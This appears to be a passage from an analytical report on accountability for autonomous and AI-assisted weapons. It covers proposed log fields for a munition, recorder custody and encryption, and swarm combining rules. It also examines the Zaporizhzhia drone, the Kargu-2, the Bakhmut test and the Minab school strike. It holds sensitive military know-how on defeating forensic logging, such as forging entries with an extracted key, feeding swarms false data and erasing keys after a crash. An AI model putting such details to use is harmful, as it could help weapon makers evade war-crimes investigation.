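| Question | Field | Use in the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Serial number and launch point | Connects the fragments to a brigade |
| | Time and position throughout the flight | Places the munition over the road at 14:25 |
| | Warhead type and arming time | Helps explain why four people died |
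| Why | Digests of the software and target profile | Identify the exact version to test |
| | Every object detected, with images, labels and scores | Shows whether the truck matched throughout or only briefly |
| | Score required for an attack | Shows whether the update made the difference |
| | Faults, jamming and lost links | Tests the theory of a corrupted camera feed |
| Who | Individual identities, with no shared logins | Separates the operator from the technicians |
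| | Who chose the profile, area, time limit and warhead | Locates each human choice before launch |
| | What the screen displayed, and for how long | Shows whether a warning about pipes appeared |
| | Training date and the version used in training | Shows what the operator had a chance to learn |
| | Approvals and waivers, with reasons and conditions | Leads to officials and engineers |
| | Degree of human control at each moment | Shows whether anyone could have stopped the dive |

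For the last field, an army could use the scale in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* by Amoroso and Tamburrini. At level 1 a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2 a person chooses among targets that a program suggests, and at level 3 a person must approve the program's choice. At level 4 a program attacks but a person can abort, and at level 5 it attacks without further human involvement. The level can change during a flight, so a record that gave one level for the whole mission would be misleading. For example, if the operator had a video link and could abort until jamming cut the connection at 14:19, the munition moved from level 4 to level 5 six minutes before the strike.

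The log can contain a digest of the test report and the time the operator opened it, so that nobody can later substitute a report with a clearer warning undetected. It cannot record everything the operator knew.

### Destruction, capture and custody

Storage is the easiest of the practical problems. Forty minutes of video at two megabits a second takes up about 600 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Recorders save space by overwriting their oldest data. Winfield and colleagues note that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. A munition's recorder should have room for the entire flight, since the important error may have occurred at launch.

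Getting the data out before the explosion is harder. A protected recorder adds weight, and jamming or an order to keep radio silence may prevent the munition from transmitting video. It might still be able to send a 32-byte SHA-256 digest. But nobody can rebuild an image from its digest, so the digest would help mainly if a search team later found the memory chip and needed to verify its contents. If the munition can send slightly more data, it should send the label, the score and one compressed picture of its target, which would show investigators the pipes.

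An enemy who captures an unexploded munition could learn its launch point and what its software looks for. To prevent this, the munition can encrypt its log with a key that cannot decrypt it, while the army keeps the matching decryption key. If the munition also signs its entries to prove their origin, it has to carry a signing key, which an enemy might extract and use to forge entries. Each munition therefore needs its own signing key, and auditors should distrust any entry dated after the munition was lost.

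Secrecy also limits what an army will show to outsiders. Gubrud and Altmann expected a state to reveal selected details of a record while keeping the rest hidden. A single digest for the whole record does not allow this, because an inspector needs all the data to recalculate it. The console would have to calculate a digest for each field and then chain the digests together. It should also mix a long random number into each field. Otherwise an inspector could identify the operator by calculating the digest of every possible staff number and looking for a match.

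Custody of the keys and digests determines who can tamper with the log. If the army holds everything, it can delete the log or rewrite the whole chain. An outside body that holds the digests can prove that a record existed, though it cannot read the record. The army could split the unlocking key with that body so that neither could read the log alone, but the army could still withhold its half. It could also avoid leaving any digest by using an unregistered munition.

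Armies must also decide what investigators may use the log for. In aviation, investigators may use the information they collect about a major accident only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. Winfield and colleagues explain that similar rules within companies encourage staff to speak openly. An inquiry into a possible war crime could hardly accept that restriction on the log. An army could give prosecutors the machine's data and restrict only the use of interviews with safety investigators.

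### Swarms

Recording who authorised an attack is hardest for a swarm, because several drones may contribute to one attack. *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article by Burak Oktenli for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, argues that accountability depends on the rule a swarm uses to combine its drones' readings. Engineers and commanders choose that rule long before the flight.

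Oktenli sees three arrangements for groups of drones in the war in Ukraine. In small teams, the group attacks only if each drone's own targeting threshold is met. In larger operations, planners expect to lose many drones and count the mission a success if enough reach their targets. Some Russian long-range strikes reportedly use a lead drone that coordinates the others.

Suppose three drones score the pipe truck 0.92, 0.90 and 0.70 as a rocket launcher, and an attack requires a score of 0.80.

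| Combining rule | Result | Human choice to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone must reach 0.80 | No attack | Who set the threshold |
| Two of the three must reach 0.80 | Attack | Who accepted that one drone could disagree |
| The average must reach 0.80 | Attack (average 0.84) | Who chose to average the scores |
| The leader's score decides | Attack, unless the 0.70 drone leads | Who set the leader's parameters |

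Every row has the same drones, readings and operator, so the combining rule alone determines whether the swarm attacks. A log of only the final decision would hide the 0.70, much as the average hid the 97% in Verdiesen's example.

Oktenli considers the small-team arrangement relatively easy to trace because human confirmations are "explicit and recorded". That holds if each drone has a pilot, as was reportedly the case for the roughly 100 drones in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025. But if software checks the thresholds, a unanimous swarm has three machine confirmations and no human ones.

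The log also has to record which drones were in the swarm at the time of the decision. If the drone that scored the truck at 0.70 had crashed a minute earlier, the other two would have been unanimous. An engineer also has to choose whether "every drone" means every drone launched or every drone still flying, and the commander may not have been told about that choice.

Oktenli wants every state to keep records that nobody can alter afterwards, but warns that an enemy could make those records misleading by feeding a drone swarm slightly false information for weeks. The drones' readings would agree with one another and the logs would look orderly, so investigators would have to compare the readings with independent evidence, such as satellite images.

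According to the article, a commander "cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required". The ICRC holds that there is always at least one such decision, to launch the swarm. But the commander may not know how the swarm handles disagreement, which makes it harder to show that they foresaw a particular strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini would avoid much of the problem by treating swarming as a strong reason for a person to choose each target. That requires a working radio link, and jamming is a major reason both sides in Ukraine are moving more targeting on board.

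Oktenli recommends that the legal review of a new weapon examine its combining rule. The reviewers would have to identify where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation. If they approved averaging without asking what happens when one drone disagrees, a record of their approval would lead investigators to them as well as to the operator.

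## The Zaporizhzhia drone of July 2026: reconstruction from wreckage

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The people who launched the drone were on the other side of the front line, so Ukrainian investigators could not question them or ask for their records and had to work from the wreckage.

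Seven weeks later, on 24 August, The New York Times reported that investigators had concluded that software on the drone, rather than a person, was choosing its aim point. Most public knowledge of the evidence comes from other outlets' summaries of that article. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the remains of this drone and of other Molniyas, the mass-produced attack drones that Russia had sent against the city in waves. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where its software would pick an object to hit, probably a propane tank.

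Russia and Ukraine already used machine vision on a large scale, but only to lock onto a target that an operator had chosen. The investigators therefore had to rule out that an operator had chosen this target, and that the drone was a simpler type that flies to a fixed point without recognising anything.

| Evidence | Pilot steers by radio | Drone flies to a preset point | Operator picks an object on video and drone homes in | Software picks the object |
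|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and camera | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No antenna | Hardly fits | Fits | Hardly fits | Fits |
| No radio signals | Hardly fits | Fits | Hardly fits | Fits |
| Stored terrain images | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| List of objects to attack | Hardly fits | Hardly fits | Fits | Fits |

No single piece of evidence is enough to show how the drone was guided. The missing antenna and the radio silence are evidence that nobody was watching the drone's video, and the list of objects is evidence that the drone was not flying to a preset point.

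### The computer, the antenna and the radio silence

The computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American chip company Nvidia sells for robotics and computer vision, from $249. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Nvidia has no obvious reason to help Ukraine's case, so its confirmation is the most independent part of the evidence. But Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

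A Jetson Orin can recognise objects in live video, which can let a drone choose its own target, but the module has other uses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons. An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media thought that in one of them, a Shahed attack drone, it served only to guide the final approach, like the seeker in a missile.

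The Molniyas carried cameras but no antennas, which suggests that the cameras were not meant for a remote pilot. An explosion could have torn the antenna off a single burnt wreck, but some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July.

A drone without an antenna may still be following a person's exact instructions. *AI操控 俄軍無人機自主奪命*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, notes that earlier drones either had a radio pilot or flew to coordinates entered beforehand. Russian and Ukrainian forces also steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which needs no antenna and gives off no radio signal. Investigators should therefore look for a cable spool as well as an antenna.

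Ukrainian air defence officials said the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted. This is the only one of the five pieces of evidence that comes from the flight itself. It suggests that nobody was watching the drone's video, so nobody could have called off the attack in the last seconds. The drone might still have received commands without transmitting, or sent a brief signal that Ukrainian sensors missed, but a pilot without video could hardly have picked out a propane tank.

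According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, air defence commanders first suspected autonomy because of the computer and the missing antennas, but considered it confirmed only after further forensic work.

### What investigators read in the module

The module was unencrypted, so investigators could read its contents. They found terrain images and code specifying which kinds of objects the drone would attack.

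The terrain images help explain how the drone navigated. Ukrainian intelligence thinks that the V2U, another Russian drone with the same module, compares its camera's view with stored photographs because jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. A Molniya flying to a preset point could carry the same images, so they don't help much in determining who would have picked the tank. But if they covered the building that the drone failed to clear, they would help show that the person who planned the flight could have known it was in the way.

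The code is the strongest evidence, because a drone flying to a preset point would have no use for a list of things to attack. Image-recognition software typically draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a class number and a score. A human-readable list matches the numbers to names such as "propane tank", and further instructions determine what the drone does when it finds one.

Investigators need to see those further instructions as well as the list, because software might learn to recognise objects for reasons other than attack, such as rivers in order to navigate or people in order to avoid them. The published summaries describe classes that the drone had learned to recognise and attack, but they do not reproduce the instruction that would make it dive at a tank it had recognised.

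The list also does not show how well the software recognised propane tanks. Investigators could test this by running the recovered software on photographs of the station taken from the direction of the drone's approach. Meduza and Tom's Hardware mention no such test. Zaporizhzhia's defenders have already propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

Reports differ on which drone the code came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. If the readable module came from another drone in the group that failed to explode, investigators inferred the fatal drone's settings from it. That would be reasonable for mass-produced weapons launched together, but operators may load different lists for different targets, especially while they are still experimenting.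 Ukraine could settle the matter by publishing which drone each module came from.

The account of what the code contains comes from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. 聯合新聞網 reports that she added "if confirmed". Ukraine could make confirmation easier by giving outside experts an exact copy of the module's storage. If an outside body had received a digest of that storage on the day of recovery, the experts could also check that nobody had altered it since.

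### The wall and the propane tanks

The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It never reached a propane tank, so investigators have to explain the choice of target and the three deaths separately.

According to the investigators, a person selected the gas station and the drone struck a wall. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, instead states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station".

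The list of objects indicates what the drone was set to do when it reached the station, but not whether the software had found a tank before the crash. The drone may still have been navigating by its terrain images, in which case a drone with a preset aim point could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. Or the software may have detected a tank beyond the building and steered straight for it without allowing for the building. Its choice of target would then have helped to cause the deaths. Wind or damage from ground fire could also have brought the drone down early.

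A log of each detection, like the one Uber's car kept in Tempe, would help distinguish these explanations. The published summaries mention no such log. If the drone's program held its detections only in working memory, they disappeared when the power failed.

The explanation affects whom investigators would want to question. If the drone was still navigating, they would start with the person who planned a route past an apartment building and the officer who approved it. If it was steering for a tank, they would also want to know whether its engineers had tested it among tall buildings. In either case, a court judging proportionality would consider the harm the attackers expected from blowing up a propane tank at a city gas station, even though the tank did not explode.

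### Who chose the gas station

Someone decided that the software should attack propane tanks. The same person or someone else chose the station, loaded the terrain images and launched the drone. The list of objects does not identify any of these people.

The list is also not evidence of a crime by itself. A depot that supplies an army can be a lawful target, and Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested its own autonomous system against fuel storage in occupied Crimea. According to the investigators, a person chose to send the drone to a gas station in a city. That choice would be more incriminating than the list if the station had no military use.

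Autonomy may therefore matter less to responsibility for this strike than the headlines suggest. In the truck case, the operator chose an area of sixteen square kilometres and never considered the truck. The Zaporizhzhia operator chose one gas station and left the software to decide only which part of it to hit. A prosecutor would want to prove that the operator chose the station, but the summaries do not explain how investigators identified it as the destination. Terrain images that ended at the station would be good evidence.

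The hardware may help investigators trace the supply chain. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence read the markings on a Jetson Orin module from a Russian cruise missile and dated the module to March 2025, after Western countries had restricted exports to Russia. But Nvidia says it cannot track modules after selling them, and whoever bought this one may have known nothing about the strike.

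The files could be more useful, because unencrypted storage often preserves dates, account names and programmers' notes. A name in the code would probably belong to an engineer or a technician, so investigators would need other evidence to identify the commander, such as an intercepted call, a captured order or a witness.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In an earlier and better-known case, investigators had no software to read. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there, wrote that during a 2020 offensive by forces allied to the Tripoli government, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition. The Panel said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data connection to their operator.

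The Panel's wording does not support some news outlets' reports that a drone had hunted people down without instructions. The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and the sentence about programming describes what the munitions could do but gives no evidence of a particular attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

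The Panel was thorough where the embargo required it. To show that the cargo ship Bana had carried weapons to Tripoli, it used gaps in the ship's tracking signal, a fuel receipt from the port, photographs taken on board and the testimony of three crew members. Its annex on the Kargu-2, by contrast, is a one-page graphic. To find that Turkey had broken the embargo, the Panel had to establish that Turkey supplied the munition, not how the munition chose its targets.

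The French site Theatrum Belli adds that the Panel worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic, relying on testimony and social media. Without sensors to intercept the drones' radio traffic, the Panel could hardly have known that they were operating autonomously. Ukrainian air defence had watched for radio signals at Zaporizhzhia, which gave Ukrainian investigators an advantage before they opened a drone.

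Turkey denied the claim. According to The EurAsian Times, Guleryuz, of the manufacturer STM, said the Kargu-2 used autonomy only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. Yet George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) points out that STM had advertised autonomous attack capabilities. An inquiry can't rely on either the advertising or the denial, since the company had an interest in both.

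UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether the strike had been autonomous, partly because an autonomous drone looks like any other from the ground. Zak Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason who had helped publicize the case, also said nobody knew whether the weapon had attacked people autonomously.

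### The Bakhmut test

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. The claim came from one senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises his account, in which ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode flew to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and attacked whatever their software found. They had no radio link and sent no video. Piloted drones that visited the area afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

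Nobody watched the attacks, so the claim that the drone killed soldiers is an inference from what drone pilots saw later. Soldiers near Bakhmut could also have died from artillery or another drone. To check, investigators would need pictures of the same ground from just before the launch and fragments from beside the bodies. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has published video or other proof.

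The meaning of "Terminator" is uncertain. Kokhanovskyy describes drones that had no connection to an operator after launch. Roman Svitan, a military expert and flight instructor, says in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that it is software that takes over when a drone loses its connection. With that software, an operator might have picked a target before the link failed. Which description is right could determine whether a person or the software chose the soldiers, and an outsider can't tell without the code or the orders for the test.

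The Bakhmut account is more useful than the Zaporizhzhia evidence in one respect, because someone on the launching side has described a deliberate test. Ukrainian rules effectively prohibit software from making the final decision to attack people, so an inquiry could ask who authorised an exception. Ukraine could get the orders, the search area and the software from its own side.

### If the module had been encrypted or destroyed

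Encryption would have kept investigators from reading the list of objects, their main evidence against a preset aim point. They would still have known about the computer, the lack of antennas and the radio silence, but all three also fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates. Ukrainian military intelligence faced a similar difficulty with a Shahed-type drone in which it found a Jetson computer and upgraded video-streaming equipment. UNITED24 Media reports only that the system "is believed to" enable target recognition and guidance in the final approach.

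Intact drones might have given investigators another way to find out. An encrypted module has to decrypt its own software to run it, so engineers could try switching one on, showing pictures of tanks, trucks and houses to its camera, and recording how the steering responds. They would learn only about the objects they thought to show it. A careful designer could also make the module erase its key after a crash.

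If the fatal drone's module had been the only one destroyed, investigators would have lost less evidence, because they could have relied on modules from nearby drones, as they may have done. Their conclusion would then depend on how alike the drones were. Finding the same list on several recovered modules would help to show that they were alike.

If every drone had exploded completely, investigators would have had fragments, the radio silence and the pattern of hits. Repeated hits on propane tanks would suggest that the drones recognised them, although accurate coordinates could produce the same pattern. Hits on tanks that had moved since the last available satellite image would be harder to explain by coordinates, so the exact position of each tank would be worth recording.

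The investigators benefited because Russia had not encrypted the modules and several warheads had not exploded. Now that both facts are public, Russia has a reason to encrypt the next batch, and its engineers will presumably try to make the warheads more reliable. Ukrainian investigators may never again be able to read as much data from a captured drone.

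## The Minab school strike of February 2026: a human decision built on AI-supported targeting

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have already chosen and located, so the missiles were not autonomous weapons. Staff at US Central Command, which ran the American side of the campaign, had prepared the target with decision-support software, and officers had reviewed and approved the target.

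Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could not reach the people who launched the drone, but after Minab the Pentagon had the files and could interview the people involved. Nine months later, the public still does not know who chose the school. Secrecy is part of the reason, but officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry also describe many small decisions by people who thought they were dealing with a naval facility, and apparently none of them considered a school.

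Nobody has published a final death toll. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. A Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the toll at more than 150, with at least 123 children. UN special rapporteurs wrote of at least 168 dead in a letter to the US government, which the UN human rights office has made public (OHCHR, 2026). Iranian state media also gave 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. These differences have little bearing on proportionality, because the attackers apparently expected no children there.

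### The missiles and where they were aimed

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Outside investigators could check that claim without any American records. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, located where an Iranian news agency had filmed a missile diving into the compound. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which Iran is not known to have. Officials later told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

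The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reported in September 2026, concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact". It counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) had already reported direct hits on at least eight structures across the compound. A building-by-building list of aim points would produce this pattern, whereas a second missile would be unlikely to hit the same building if the first had gone astray.

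So someone had put the school building on a list, and the evidence of who did it and why is in American files.

### An old classification and a visible school

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). American intelligence had classified the building as a naval facility. A wall between the school and the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, showing people in front of the building. The walls and grounds had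 apparently been repainted since September 2024.

Such images are commercially available, but the planners apparently used an old one. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it would date from about 2019, when the wall and the painted playground were already there, so its age does not explain the mistake. Investigators would need to find the exact image and establish whether anyone had looked at it closely.

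The base next door may have made the error harder to notice. Amnesty's December image also shows new gates and two probable guard posts in the IRGC compound. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. An analyst who checked the site as a whole could have seen a working base and found nothing to correct, but one who checked the school building separately should have noticed the playground. The public does not know which kind of check the Americans made, or who first classified the building and on what evidence.

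### The note that never reached the target database

One American analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, is also responsible for MARS, an automated replacement that is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, the building came up for review several times, but nobody updated its entry.

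People who used the analyst's tool could have read the note, but planners working from MIDB could not. Accounts of the note's contents differ. The Los Angeles Times describes remarks about modifications to the site, while The Decoder's headline refers to a note saying that the building was a school. A reader who saw a remark about a new wall would have had reason to look again, but one who saw the word "school" would have known that the building was presumed to be civilian. Investigators would need to know what the note said, whether the analyst could propose a correction to MIDB, and whether it was anyone's job to pass such notes on.

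The US government therefore had the information, but the people who approved the target apparently did not, a split like the one between the engineer and the commander in the truck case. The split matters less to the state's responsibility here, because the analyst and the approvers all worked for the state.

Officials pointed to this neglected data from the start. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relayed The New York Times' account of the preliminary inquiry. According to that account, Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. If so, people failed to maintain a database, and the mistake could have happened without any AI.

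A later account puts more of the blame on commanders. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in blaming US commanders, but CNN has no such interest. If the report is right, the system may have recorded who bypassed each warning and when. Investigators would then have to check whether the Minab entry carried a warning, since a general problem with Iranian targets would not prove that it did.

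### From an entry to a point on a map

Someone at Central Command had to turn the database entry into coordinates for a particular building. If that person measured them on a recent image, the playground was visible to them. If a person or a program copied them from an old file, anyone involved may not have looked at the building at all. The record of the coordinates should identify who produced them, when, and from which image, but none of that is public.

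There may also have been a more recent reason to attack. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the UN mission reported that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that offices passed along an old entry without examining it. A report on a commander's whereabouts would have an author and a date, and whoever received it would have had good reason to check the building's current state. Investigators should establish whether such a report existed before they accept that stale data was the whole cause.

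### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources so that staff can find targets, plan attacks and direct forces in one place. It included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Central Command wanted to cripple the IRGC's navy before Iran could respond. A program that ranked sites by that aim would have placed a naval facility near the top, so the ranking may have been correct even though the entry was wrong. A human planner with the same entry might have ranked it just as high.

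In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's objectives. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. Human reviews came later, so this does not mean that each target received only minutes of attention. But if staff had spent hours preparing the list, one of them might have opened an image and wondered about the soccer pitch.

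The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had relied on their computer. Some expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If they took the absence of a warning to mean that the site had been checked, they had less reason to check it themselves.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. Palantir's denial and the officials' criticism can both be true, since software can work as specified while its users believe it does more.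 Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since Palantir sells the system and officials may prefer an inquiry that spreads the blame to a supplier.

The contract would show who was supposed to check the data, but not what the staff had learned about the system. To find that out, investigators need the training material, the manual and any messages in which Palantir's people described it. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some with clearances to work at Central Command's headquarters, so some of the explanations may have been given in conversation.

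The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that planners can choose which datasets such a platform uses, and that the platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. On this view, using old imagery was a preventable failure of configuration, so investigators should find out who chose the settings. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The earlier version therefore probably could not do this, although it may have been able to display an entry's age. Displaying the age only helps someone who wonders whether the building has changed, while the new functions are meant to find the problem unprompted.

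The public does not know what part, if any, the language model played in selecting this target. It may have ranked the site, summarised the file on it or not processed it at all. The New Indian Express correctly notes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack a school. Even if the model wrote a justification for the target, the reasons it gave might not be what led to its recommendation.

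### The optional check and the approval

American doctrine leaves the decision to strike to a commander. It also provides for target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting. Investigators should be able to find out easily from the command's files, which would lead them to whoever confirmed the target's classification or whoever decided to skip vetting.

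The site still had to pass intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), lawyers and commanders. After deep staff cuts, nobody from the command's civilian-harm team reviewed it. Officials said confidence in the site's classification as military remained high throughout, according to The New Indian Express.

Many reviews give strong protection only if the reviewers use different evidence. Suppose six reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a wrong classification. If they check independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 15,600. If they all rely on the same wrong database entry and none looks at the building, all six will miss the error.

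Reviewers may also have been answering different questions. A lawyer who reads "IRGC naval facility" may correctly approve the target, because such a facility can be a lawful target. An imagery specialist may confirm only that the coordinates match the intended building. A commander may ask whether destroying the facility serves the plan. Each could answer honestly and competently without anyone checking whether the building was still a naval facility. The commander's signature would prove that a person approved the strike, but that person would have approved it against a facility that no longer existed.

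American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which made scrutiny harder. One lawyer spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need more than 83 hours. But a team could have divided the work over several days, and five minutes may be enough to open a recent image and see a playground. Whether a reviewer did so would depend on whether they thought it was their job.

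An army could test before a war how well its reviewers check targets. Suppose that in an exercise it hid 20 false targets, such as a clinic listed as an ammunition depot, among 1,000 real ones. If the reviewers rejected only three of the false targets, they would have caught 15% of the errors, and officers who read that result could hardly say later that they had trusted the reviews.

Cooper has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing in the reporting on Minab contradicts him, but his statement does not show what the humans checked. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the programme that gave Maven its name, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that he was already struggling to fill such jobs in 2017. If he is right, some of the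 fault belongs to officials who let the staff shrink long before the strike.

### The Pentagon inquiry and the UN mission

In March, Cooper ordered the Pentagon's investigation into the strike his own command had carried out, much as General Crist did after the Vincennes shootdown. The Pentagon later raised the inquiry to a higher level. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN. Evidence can be lost during such a delay.

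The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the inquiry had found an accumulation of smaller mistakes and no single catastrophic decision. They spoke anonymously and could share only part of what they knew, so outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supports that conclusion. It is plausible, but it would also help anyone who had made a large mistake avoid blame.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and that senior officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the elections. The Pentagon had apparently still not published it by early December. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. But the Pentagon could put off that deadline for as long as it called the investigation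 ongoing, and the committee might not make the report public.

The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it worked without American files, using satellite images, video, munitions analysis and interviews. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely* quotes the mission's finding that the failure to update the database and verify the building went "beyond mere negligence". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's further conclusion that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

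The mission therefore took the broader reading of "wilfully", and the same facts might not be enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute.

The mission's finding of recklessness is also hard to reconcile with the officials' account, because a reviewer who was highly confident in the classification was not aware of a substantial risk that it was wrong. The finding fits senior officials better. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 a congressional watchdog reported long-standing deficiencies in the database system. An official who knew this and ordered 1,000 strikes in a day could expect some entries to be wrong without knowing which. The mission also cited public statements by Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as signs that the administration had given civilian protection a low priority. Those statements are evidence of the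 leadership's attitude but do not show what anyone knew about Minab.

The US State Department said it gave no credibility to the findings, citing the US withdrawal from the Human Rights Council. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In the remarks Gulf News quoted, neither addressed the evidence about the school.

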